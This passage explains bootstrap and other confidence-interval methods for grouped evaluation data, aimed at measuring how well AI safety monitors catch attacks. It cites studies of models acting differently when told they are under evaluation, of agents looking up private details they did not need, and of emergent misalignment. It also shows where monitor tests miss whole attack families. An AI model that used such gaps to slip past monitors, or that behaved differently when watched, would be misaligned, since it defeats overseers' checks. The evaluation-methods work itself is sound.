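Chance variation in the responses makes the groups' measured recalls differ more from one another, so the cluster bootstrap already accounts for it. Resampling the responses as well counts part of this variation twice. With a ρ of 0.1, the extra step makes intervals about 22% wider if each group has three cases and 11% wider if each has 30.

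The hierarchical bootstrap's wider intervals can still be more accurate. With few groups, the cluster bootstrap tends to underestimate the variation between them, and the extra width can make up for this. In Anglin's simulations of 5 to 50 people, the hierarchical bootstrap was more accurate when each person contributed about 30 texts, but its intervals were too wide when each contributed about three. With hundreds of groups, the cluster bootstrap doesn't need this correction and is the better default.

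### How much grouping changes the interval

Resampling by group can widen intervals only modestly when there are many small groups. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, compared research proposals that four language models wrote for each of 200 sets of papers. Another model judged which proposal was better in each of the six pairs per set, or 1,200 pairs in all. Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 pairs made the intervals for the models' strengths 11% to 27% wider, a design effect of about 1.2 to 1.6. The ranking of the four models was the same in all 10,000 resamples with either method. The study measured proposal writing rather than attack detection, so a monitor's design effect could be quite different.

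When the groups are equal in size, the design effect can't exceed the group size B, even if ρ is 1. The three solutions per question in the physics study could therefore make an interval at most √3, or about 1.7, times as wide. Fifty responses per question could make it about seven times as wide.

Changing how groups are defined can matter much more. The *MISLEADQA* dataset contains 959 questions that test whether misleading statements in a prompt lead a model to a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues first formed 489 groups of questions about the same US state's minimum wage or derived from the same original question. They then repeated the analysis with 132 larger groups, which also combined questions that shared documents or sources for the wrong answer options. In their first main comparison, false statements misled models 46 points more often than true statements about the wrong date, place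 or entity.

| | 489 groups | 132 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5% interval for the difference | 42 to 50 points | 30 to 57 points |
| Width | 8 points | 27 points |

In the six repeated comparisons, the larger groups made the intervals 2.5 to 4.1 times as wide, and one small effect was no longer clearly different from zero.

Most of this change probably comes from one group, which contains all 400 minimum-wage questions. About 37% of resamples leave it out, and others include it two or more times. The difference between false and true statements was 63 to 69 points on these questions and 21 to 55 points on the other types, so the overall result depends on how often the group appears. The wide interval suits a claim about new kinds of question. For a claim about the same mix of question types, it would be better to keep the share of minimum-wage questions fixed and resample states within that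 share.

Grouping can also make an interval narrower. In the medical study, Lee and colleagues measured how often agents looked up identifying details they didn't need. Grouping by patient gave design effects between 0.28 and 0.88, so the intervals were 6% to 47% narrower than if the researchers had treated every trial as independent. This happened because all 100 patients went through the same combinations of tasks, user messages and privacy policies.

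Suppose there are only two user messages, and an agent always makes the unnecessary lookup after one and never after the other. If each patient's record is tested once with each message, every patient has a rate of 50%, so resampling patients always gives 50%. Treating the trials as independent would add uncertainty about how many trials involved each message, even though the researchers fixed that number. Two trials from the same patient always have opposite outcomes, so in the formula ρ is −1 and the design effect is 0.

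These narrow intervals apply only to new patients with the same tasks and messages. One agent made unnecessary lookups in 24.4% of trials (interval 23.9% to 24.8%), but the rate depended heavily on the user's message. Across three agents, it was between 0.3% and 1.3% when the user only asked for the task, and between 43% and 76% when the user falsely claimed that all lookups had been approved. A claim about new kinds of message would require resampling the seven messages in the study as groups, and the interval would be far wider.

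## Confidence intervals with few question groups

In the medical study, a claim about new kinds of user message would rest on only seven groups. Other tests have similarly few groups, even when they contain many responses. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied how training a model on narrow bad advice can make it harmful on unrelated topics. One test in that study had 5,200 judged answers to 8 distinct prompts. Resampling whole prompts is the right approach to such data, but with so few prompts, a 95% percentile interval usually contains the true value in fewer than 95% of samples.

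### Why percentile intervals are too narrow

Suppose a test set has five questions with equal numbers of positives, and a monitor's recalls on them are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. Average recall is 80%. The cluster bootstrap gives a 95% percentile interval of 68% to 92%, which is too narrow.

First, the bootstrap underestimates the variance of the average. It draws from the five questions as if they were the whole population, so it measures their spread around their own average of 80%. The true average over all possible questions is probably a bit higher or lower, and the five recalls are more spread out around that value than around 80%. The ordinary sample variance, s², corrects for this by dividing the sum of squared deviations by G − 1 instead of G, where G is the number of groups. The bootstrap makes no such correction, so

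bootstrap variance of the average = ((G − 1) / G) × (s² / G).

With five groups the variance is 20% too small. The bootstrap standard error is 6.3 points, when it should be 7.1.

Second, s² is only an estimate. If the five questions happen to be unusually similar, s² is too small and the interval is too short. The t distribution allows for this. For normally distributed group values, a 95% t interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average with five groups and 2.26 with ten, compared with about 1.96 for a percentile interval. Correcting both errors in the example gives an interval of 60% to 100%, which is 39 points wide instead of 24.

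*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) calculates the combined effect for normally distributed values. The last column follows from the paper's miss rates.

| Groups | Bootstrap standard error ÷ corrected one | 1.96 ÷ t multiplier | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 93% |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 94% |

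Hesterberg remarks that people tend to use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones, which he considers backward.

Confidence intervals for a good monitor often have worse coverage than the table suggests, because the monitor's per-question recalls aren't normally distributed. It catches nearly everything on most questions and does badly on a few. A small sample may contain none of those few, which makes the average too high and the spread too small.

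### Perfect scores and missing positives

If a monitor catches every attack on every sampled question, every resample has a recall of 100%, and the percentile interval runs from 100% to 100%. Suppose a monitor misses every attack on one question in ten and catches all the others, so its true recall is 90%. A random sample of eight questions has a 43% chance of including none of the questions with missed attacks, so the percentile interval contains the true recall at most 57% of the time.

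Anglin found the same effect with independent cases. When true recall was 95% and each sample had ten positives, the percentile interval contained the true value in only 38% of simulated samples. About 60% of such samples contain no misses.

Nadaf got a zero-width interval from a much larger test. An intervention during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0% across 83 prompts, and the interval for the relative reduction ran from 100% to 100%. This interval doesn't rule out a small remaining rate on prompts outside the test.

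An evaluator can calculate a more honest limit by hand. Let q be the share of all questions on which the monitor would catch every sampled positive. The average recall per question is at least q, and the chance that G random questions all have perfect results is q to the power G. The lowest q for which that chance is at least 5% gives a one-sided 95% limit:

lower limit on average recall = 0.05^(1/G).

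The lower confidence limit on recall is 55% for five perfect questions, 69% for eight and 86% for twenty. Showing that recall is at least 95% this way takes 59 perfect questions, the same as the number of independent positives in the earlier section on thresholds.

Five groups also allow few distinct resamples. Ignoring order, G groups give C(2G − 1, G) distinct resamples, or 126 when G is 5. In the example with five recalls, the average over a resample can take only 21 values. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use, which makes the endpoints more stable, but with five groups those resamples only repeat the same 126 combinations.

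When only some groups contain positives, recall depends only on those groups. As the previous section explained, if two of eight groups contain all the positives, recall is undefined in 10% of resamples because they contain no positives. In another 49%, all the positives come from one of the two groups. The sample size for recall is effectively two, for which the t multiplier is 12.7.

Discarding resamples that give no estimate can determine the conclusion in advance. Nadaf considered fitting a line to show how misalignment grows with the number of topics in the training data, but had results for only two numbers of topics. About a third of the resamples contained only one of these numbers and gave no slope. The rest all included the result for four topics, so their slopes were all positive. Nadaf left the slope out of the paper because an interval that could never include zero was not evidence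 of growth.

### One hard question and FPR at 95% recall

Metrics whose threshold is recomputed in each resample are the most sensitive to having few groups. Suppose a test set has six questions with 20 positives each, and a large, fixed set of negatives. On five of the questions, every positive scores just above the threshold that gives a 1% FPR. On the sixth, the positives score much lower, and catching any of them requires a threshold with a 30% FPR.

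To reach 95% recall, the monitor has to catch 114 of the 120 positives. The five easy questions supply only 100, so the threshold has to be low enough to catch 14 of the hard positives too. The hard positives outscore only 70% of negatives, so FPR at 95% recall is 30%. AUROC is 0.94 because it averages over all positives, and the 100 easy ones outscore 99% of negatives.

| Times a resample includes the hard question | Share of resamples | FPR at 95% recall | AUROC |
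|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 0.89 |
| 3 or more | 6% | 30% | 0.85 or less |

The percentile interval for FPR at 95% recall is 1% to 30%, and FPR takes only those two values. AUROC changes in steps of about 0.05, and its interval is 0.85 to 0.99. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that a seventh question would be harder than the sixth.

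If hard questions make up more than 5% of all questions, the true FPR at 95% recall is 30%, and otherwise it is 1%. One hard question in a random sample of six is consistent with a share anywhere from 0.4% to 64%, so this sample isn't enough to tell whether the FPR is 30% or 1%. If 10% of questions are hard, the true FPR is 30%, but 53% of samples of six contain no hard questions and give an interval of 1% to 1%.

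With fewer than 20 groups of equal size, each group holds more than 5% of the positives, so a single hard group can determine the FPR at 95% recall. The metric then behaves like the worst value in the sample, and Hesterberg notes that the bootstrap fails altogether for a sample's maximum. Lowering the target to 80% recall doesn't solve the problem here, because the FPR would be 1% on the full test set but 30% in about a quarter of resamples.

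The threshold that gives 95% recall is the 5th percentile of the positives' scores. In the simulations in *Composite empirical likelihood for multisample clustered data* (2016), cluster-bootstrap intervals for a single percentile worked well when samples were large or when cases in the same group were weakly correlated. A monitor test with a few groups of very similar attacks meets neither condition.

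### Anglin's simulation

Anglin tested intervals for grouped data on a simulated population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. Each person had their own probability that the classifier would be right about a text. These probabilities averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. The distribution was skewed, with about 60% of people above the average and a few far below it.

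The samples contained between 5 and 50 people. In one version each person contributed about 3 texts, and in the other about 30. For each number of people, Anglin drew 1,000 samples, calculated every type of interval, and counted how often each type contained the population value. Each bootstrap interval used 1,000 resamples.

With about 30 texts per person, the ordinary cluster bootstrap never reached 95% coverage, and it fell below 90% with fewer than 20 people. This coverage is lower than in the normal calculation above, probably because of the skew. Treating all the texts as independent gave much lower coverage, only about 65% for one of the better formulas. The table below gives results for 20 people with about 30 texts each.

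| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Cluster bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 91.7% |
| Formula with effective sample size | 93.0% |
| Formula with effective sample size and t multiplier | 94.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 94.7% |

The formula is the Agresti-Coull interval, an interval for proportions that adds two successes and two failures to the data. The pseudo-count methods add an imaginary person with one correct and one incorrect text before resampling. With 1,000 samples, the simulated coverages have a standard error of under one percentage point, so the coverages of the last two methods are indistinguishable from 95%.

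With about three texts per person, the differences were smaller. The ordinary cluster bootstrap still gave intervals too narrow, but adding pseudo-counts brought coverage close to 95%. Anglin recommends the cluster bootstrap with pseudo-counts for small groups. For larger groups, Anglin prefers a formula with both adjustments, or the hierarchical bootstrap with pseudo-counts for metrics that have no formula.

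The simulation covers proportions such as recall and precision, at one average performance and one intraclass correlation, 0.1. It provides no direct evidence about AUROC or FPR at fixed recall. A monitor that misses whole families of attacks may have a much higher intraclass correlation.

### Choosing a better interval

The best method depends mainly on the metric. "Locked rates" in the following table are recall and FPR at a threshold fixed before the test.

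| Method | Locked rates | AUROC | FPR at fixed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| t interval | yes | yes, with a clustered standard error | no |
| Expanded percentile interval | yes | yes | only with many groups |
| Adjusted Wilson interval | yes | no | no |
| Pseudo-count bootstrap | yes, with small groups | no | no |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | yes | yes | only with many groups |
| Leave-one-group-out jackknife | yes | yes | only to find influential groups |
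| Wild cluster bootstrap | yes, mainly for differences | only with per-group contributions | no |
| Bayesian hierarchical model | yes | only with a model of the scores | only with a model of the scores |

**t intervals.** When groups are similar in size, the evaluator calculates the recall in each group, averages the results, and adds and subtracts t × s/√G. Here s is the standard deviation of the group recalls, G is the number of groups that contain positives, and t has G − 1 degrees of freedom. When group sizes differ, the clustered standard error from the previous section, multiplied by √(G/(G − 1)), can replace s/√G. The same method works for comparing two monitors if the evaluator uses their difference in recall on each question.

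A t interval can extend beyond 100%, and it has zero width when all groups have the same result. It also depends on the scale used to calculate it. In the six-question example, the t interval for AUROC is 0.82 to 1.07, but calculating it on the log-odds scale and converting back gives 0.63 to 0.99. Hesterberg warns that people can choose the scale that gives the answer they want, so an evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results.

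**Expanded percentile intervals.** Hesterberg also describes a percentile interval that uses more extreme percentiles to correct both errors. For a 95% interval, the lower one is

Φ(−t × √(G / (G − 1))),

where Φ is the normal distribution function from the earlier sections. The endpoints are the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles with five groups, the 0.9th and 99.1st with ten, and the 1.6th and 98.4th with twenty. In the five-question example the interval widens from 68–92% to 62–98%, close to the t interval. It never exceeds 100% and needs no formula for the metric, so it is a convenient choice for AUROC. But it can't go beyond the values that the resamples produce, so it is no help when every group is perfect.

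**Adjusted Wilson intervals.** The Wilson interval is a standard interval for proportions that works better than the normal approximation near 0% and 100%. For grouped data, Anglin replaces the sample size with

n = effective sample size × (1.96 / t)².

If r is the measured recall, the interval is

(n × r + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √(n × r × (1 − r) + 0.96) / (n + 3.84).

In the earlier example of eight questions with 50 responses each, recall is 75% and the intraclass correlation is 0.3. The effective sample size is about 25, and the t adjustment reduces it to 17.5. The resulting interval is 52% to 89%, compared with 58% to 92% from the normal approximation with the unadjusted effective sample size.

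This is the best default for recall, precision and FPR at a locked threshold, but it requires an estimate of the intraclass correlation. If all eight questions had perfect results, the data would contain no information about that correlation. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 gives a lower limit of 82%, and assuming 1, so that each question counts as a single case, gives 59%. The evaluator should then use the cautious assumption of 1 or report the limit for perfect questions given above.

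**Pseudo-count bootstraps.** Adding an imaginary group prevents zero-width intervals, but the effect depends on the size of the real groups. With eight perfect questions of three positives each, the interval runs from about 88% to 100%. With 50 positives each, it runs from 99% to 100%, because there are only two imaginary cases and 400 real ones. But 400 responses to eight questions provide little more evidence about new questions than 24 responses do. An imaginary group the same size as the real ones would have more influence, but Anglin didn't test this.

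The method extends to F1, with one imaginary case in each cell of the confusion matrix. It doesn't extend naturally to metrics based on scores, because the imaginary cases would need scores. A single imaginary positive with a very low score could determine the FPR at 95% recall in some resamples.

**Hierarchical bootstraps.** With 30 cases per group, as in the previous section's example, resampling within groups makes intervals about 11% wider, however many groups there are. For normal data, correcting the two errors requires intervals about 10% wider with 20 groups, so the added width is about right, but 58% wider with five. With thousands of responses per question, resampling within groups would add almost no width. The hierarchical bootstrap did well in Anglin's simulation with pseudo-counts, but a developer with eight questions and 500 responses to each shouldn't rely on it.

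**Leave-one-group-out jackknife.** The evaluator removes one group at a time and recalculates the metric, which gives G values. Then

standard error = √( ((G − 1) / G) × sum of (value without a group − average of these values)² ).

For an average over equal groups, the jackknife standard error is exactly s/√G, so it avoids the bootstrap's first error. Using it with the t multiplier avoids the second. The jackknife also works for AUROC and takes only G calculations. Hesterberg reports that Google Search used a jackknife over 20 groups of users to analyse its experiments, but those groups were splits of a very large population and were probably much more alike than 20 attack topics.

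The jackknife fails for FPR at fixed recall. In the six-question example, removing the hard question gives an FPR of 1%, and removing any other question gives 30%. The resulting interval runs from −32% to 92%. The six values are still useful because they show that the result depends on a single question.

The **wild cluster bootstrap** keeps every group in every resample and randomly reverses the sign of each group's deviation. To compare two monitors, the evaluator finds the difference in recall on each question, flips the signs of these differences at random many times, and checks how often the resulting average is at least as extreme as the observed one. The evaluator usually divides each average by its standard error first. To get a confidence interval, the evaluator repeats the test for a range of possible true differences and keeps those it doesn't reject. Nadaf uses a similar sign-flip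 test for paired comparisons.

A sign-flip test keeps every question group, so it avoids resamples with no positives. However, five groups have only 32 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 6%, and a 95% interval would include every possible difference. With six groups, the smallest p-value is about 3%, which requires all six differences to have the same sign. The test also assumes that the differences are roughly symmetric, and one very hard question can violate that assumption.

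**Bayesian hierarchical models.** A Bayesian model treats each question's recall as a draw from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's average and spread. It can give a sensible interval even when recall is perfect on every question, because the prior allows for some spread. But with few questions, the result depends heavily on the prior. An evaluator should publish the interval under at least two reasonable priors. If the intervals differ a lot, the data aren't sufficient to estimate average recall reliably.

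For FPR at fixed recall with few groups, changing the metric works better than any of these intervals. The evaluator can choose the threshold on separate calibration questions, then report recall and FPR on the test questions, for which t and adjusted Wilson intervals are available. If there are no separate questions, the evaluator can find the FPR needed to reach 95% recall on each question. With six random questions, the range from the lowest to the highest FPR contains the median for all questions with a probability of at least 62/64 (about 97%), because the chance that all six fall on the same side of the median is at most 2/64. In the example, that range is also 1% to 30%, but it is an interval for the median question's FPR, not for the FPR needed to catch 95% of all attacks.

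### A bootstrap that became unstable with 20 items

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether models behave differently when told that a prompt is part of a safety evaluation. They used 20 items, each with two wordings and three framings, and sampled seven responses to each version, for a total of 840 responses per model. They treated the item as the independent unit.

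In one test, Burnat and Davidson compared the open model OLMo-3 before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. They asked whether this training changed the effect of the evaluation framing. A logistic regression with clustered standard errors gave a p-value of 0.050 for refusals and 0.025 for harmful answers.

They then ran a cluster bootstrap with 1,000 resamples of the 20 items. In each resample they divided the change in the estimated effect by that resample's own standard error, then calculated a p-value from the results. The p-value for refusals was 0.062, close to the original. For harmful answers it rose to 0.18. The regression failed completely in 26 resamples, and in others some conditions had so few harmful answers that the standard errors became unstable.

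The total of 20 items is misleading because the harmful answers were concentrated in a few of them. The trained model gave 48 harmful answers on 8 items, with 29 of them on a single item. About 36% of resamples leave that item out.

Burnat and Davidson attribute the higher p-value to a known problem with rare events and keep 0.025 as their main result for harmful answers. They note that the effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples that worked. That is reasonable evidence about these 20 items, but the resamples contain no other items. The p-value of 0.025 also depends on a normal approximation, and using a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom would raise it to about 0.04. Neither value accounts for the concentration of harmful answers in one item. The effect on harmful answers is therefore uncertain, and Burnat and Davidson describe the study as a pilot for one with 480 items.

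Burnat and Davidson also fitted a Bayesian model, which gave an interval of −1.80 to −0.51 for the effect on the log-odds scale, compared with about −1.85 to −0.13 from the regression. The Bayesian interval is narrower partly because the model assumed that framing had the same effect on every item, although it let items differ in their overall rate of harmful answers. It therefore left out one of the main reasons why another 20 items might give a different result. The approximation used to fit the model also understates extreme values in small samples. Burnat and Davidson had chosen the regression as their main analysis because 20 items are too few to estimate differences between items well.

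### How many groups are enough?

Common rules of thumb require at least 20, 30 or 50 groups. Hesterberg calls the usual rule of 30 cases inadequate. For data from an exponential distribution, which is moderately skewed, he finds that a t interval needs about 5,000 cases before the rate at which it misses the true mean on each side is within 10% of the intended 2.5%. That standard is very strict, since a rate of 3% instead of 2.5% would rarely matter when evaluating a monitor. The number of groups needed therefore depends heavily on the shape of the data and the accuracy required.

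Even 40 groups can be too few for some methods. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested a multiplier bootstrap, a relative of the wild bootstrap that uses random normal multipliers instead of random signs. The test measured how often the intervals covered all ten results in a family at once, with a target of 95%. With 40 groups, coverage was 90.6% to 93.5%. Rescaling with the t distribution raised it to between 93.8% and 95.2%, and a more conservative t method, which corrected for the number of comparisons, gave 96.4% to 97.6%.

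The same study shows why the number of groups can mislead. In a design that weighted groups unequally, the effective sample size was 20. Doubling the number of groups from 40 to 80 without changing the effective sample size left the chance of detecting a ten-point effect at about 4%. With 200 groups and an effective sample size of 100, the chance was 40%. A monitor test has the same problem if most of its positives come from a few questions.

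Other evidence is more favourable to small samples. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) simulated data with two overlapping kinds of group, as when attacks are grouped by both topic and jailbreak method. Leaving out a small-sample correction hurt coverage with 5 groups of each kind, and with 10 for some intervals, but made little difference with 30 or more. The paper's percentile bootstrap was generally reliable even with few groups, perhaps because resampling both kinds of group at once adds enough variation to offset the intervals' usual narrowness. This result doesn't apply to the ordinary cluster bootstrap, for which Anglin found coverage below 90% with fewer than 20 groups.

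The minimum number of question groups depends on the metric. Five groups can give a valid t interval for average recall if the groups' recalls are roughly normally distributed, although the interval will be wide. A sign-flip test needs at least six groups to reach significance at the 5% level. With fewer than 20 groups of equal size, a single hard group can determine FPR at 95% recall, and even with 60 the result may depend on the worst three. An evaluator can plan a test by choosing the widest interval that would still be useful and calculating how many questions it requires.

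### New questions and unseen kinds of question

As the previous section showed, new questions increase the effective sample size far more than extra responses to old ones do. They also lower the t multiplier. In the example with eight questions, 50 responses each and a recall of 75%, the t interval extends 20.3 points on either side. Doubling the number of responses per question reduces that only to 20.1 points, while adding eight new questions with 50 responses each reduces it to 12.9. Extra responses to old questions are still worthwhile when the claim is about those questions, or when each question has so few responses that its own recall is mostly noise.

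New questions help most when they come from the same population as future attacks. Even then, a random sample of twenty questions has a 12% chance of containing none of a kind that makes up 10% of attacks, and if the monitor can't detect that kind, the test won't show it. Test questions usually aren't a random sample, and a kind of attack the evaluator never thought of has no chance of being included. Resampling the existing questions can't show how the monitor would do on it, and a Bayesian model relies on the assumption that new questions resemble the old ones. That assumption can be badly wrong. In the earlier jailbreak tests, one detector's recall ranged from almost zero to over 90% depending on the attack family.

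A bootstrap over questions also leaves out the variation that comes from training the monitor. Nadaf notes that resampling prompts shows how a result might change with other prompts but not with another training run. For some comparisons, Nadaf therefore trained models several times with different random seeds and added the variation between them to the interval. A developer who plans to retrain a monitor regularly should do the same. If the developer will deploy one fixed monitor, its interval doesn't need this extra variation.

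With few groups, the evaluator can list the result for every question. Two monitors might both have a recall of 83% on six questions with equal numbers of positives. One catches 83% of the positives on each question, while the other catches every positive on five questions and none on the sixth. A reader would worry about random misses in the first case and about one type of attack in the second. The percentile interval would have zero width for the first monitor and run from 50% to 100% for the second, but it would not identify the question that the second monitor missed.

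The list should include a short description of each question's topic, its number of positives and negatives, and its recall and FPR at the locked threshold. The counts should appear next to the percentages because a recall of 0% on a question with two positives is weak evidence. If the questions are too dangerous to publish, general labels such as "phishing" or "malware" would show readers which topics the misses fall under. For AUROC, the evaluator can list the share of all negatives that each question's positives outscore.
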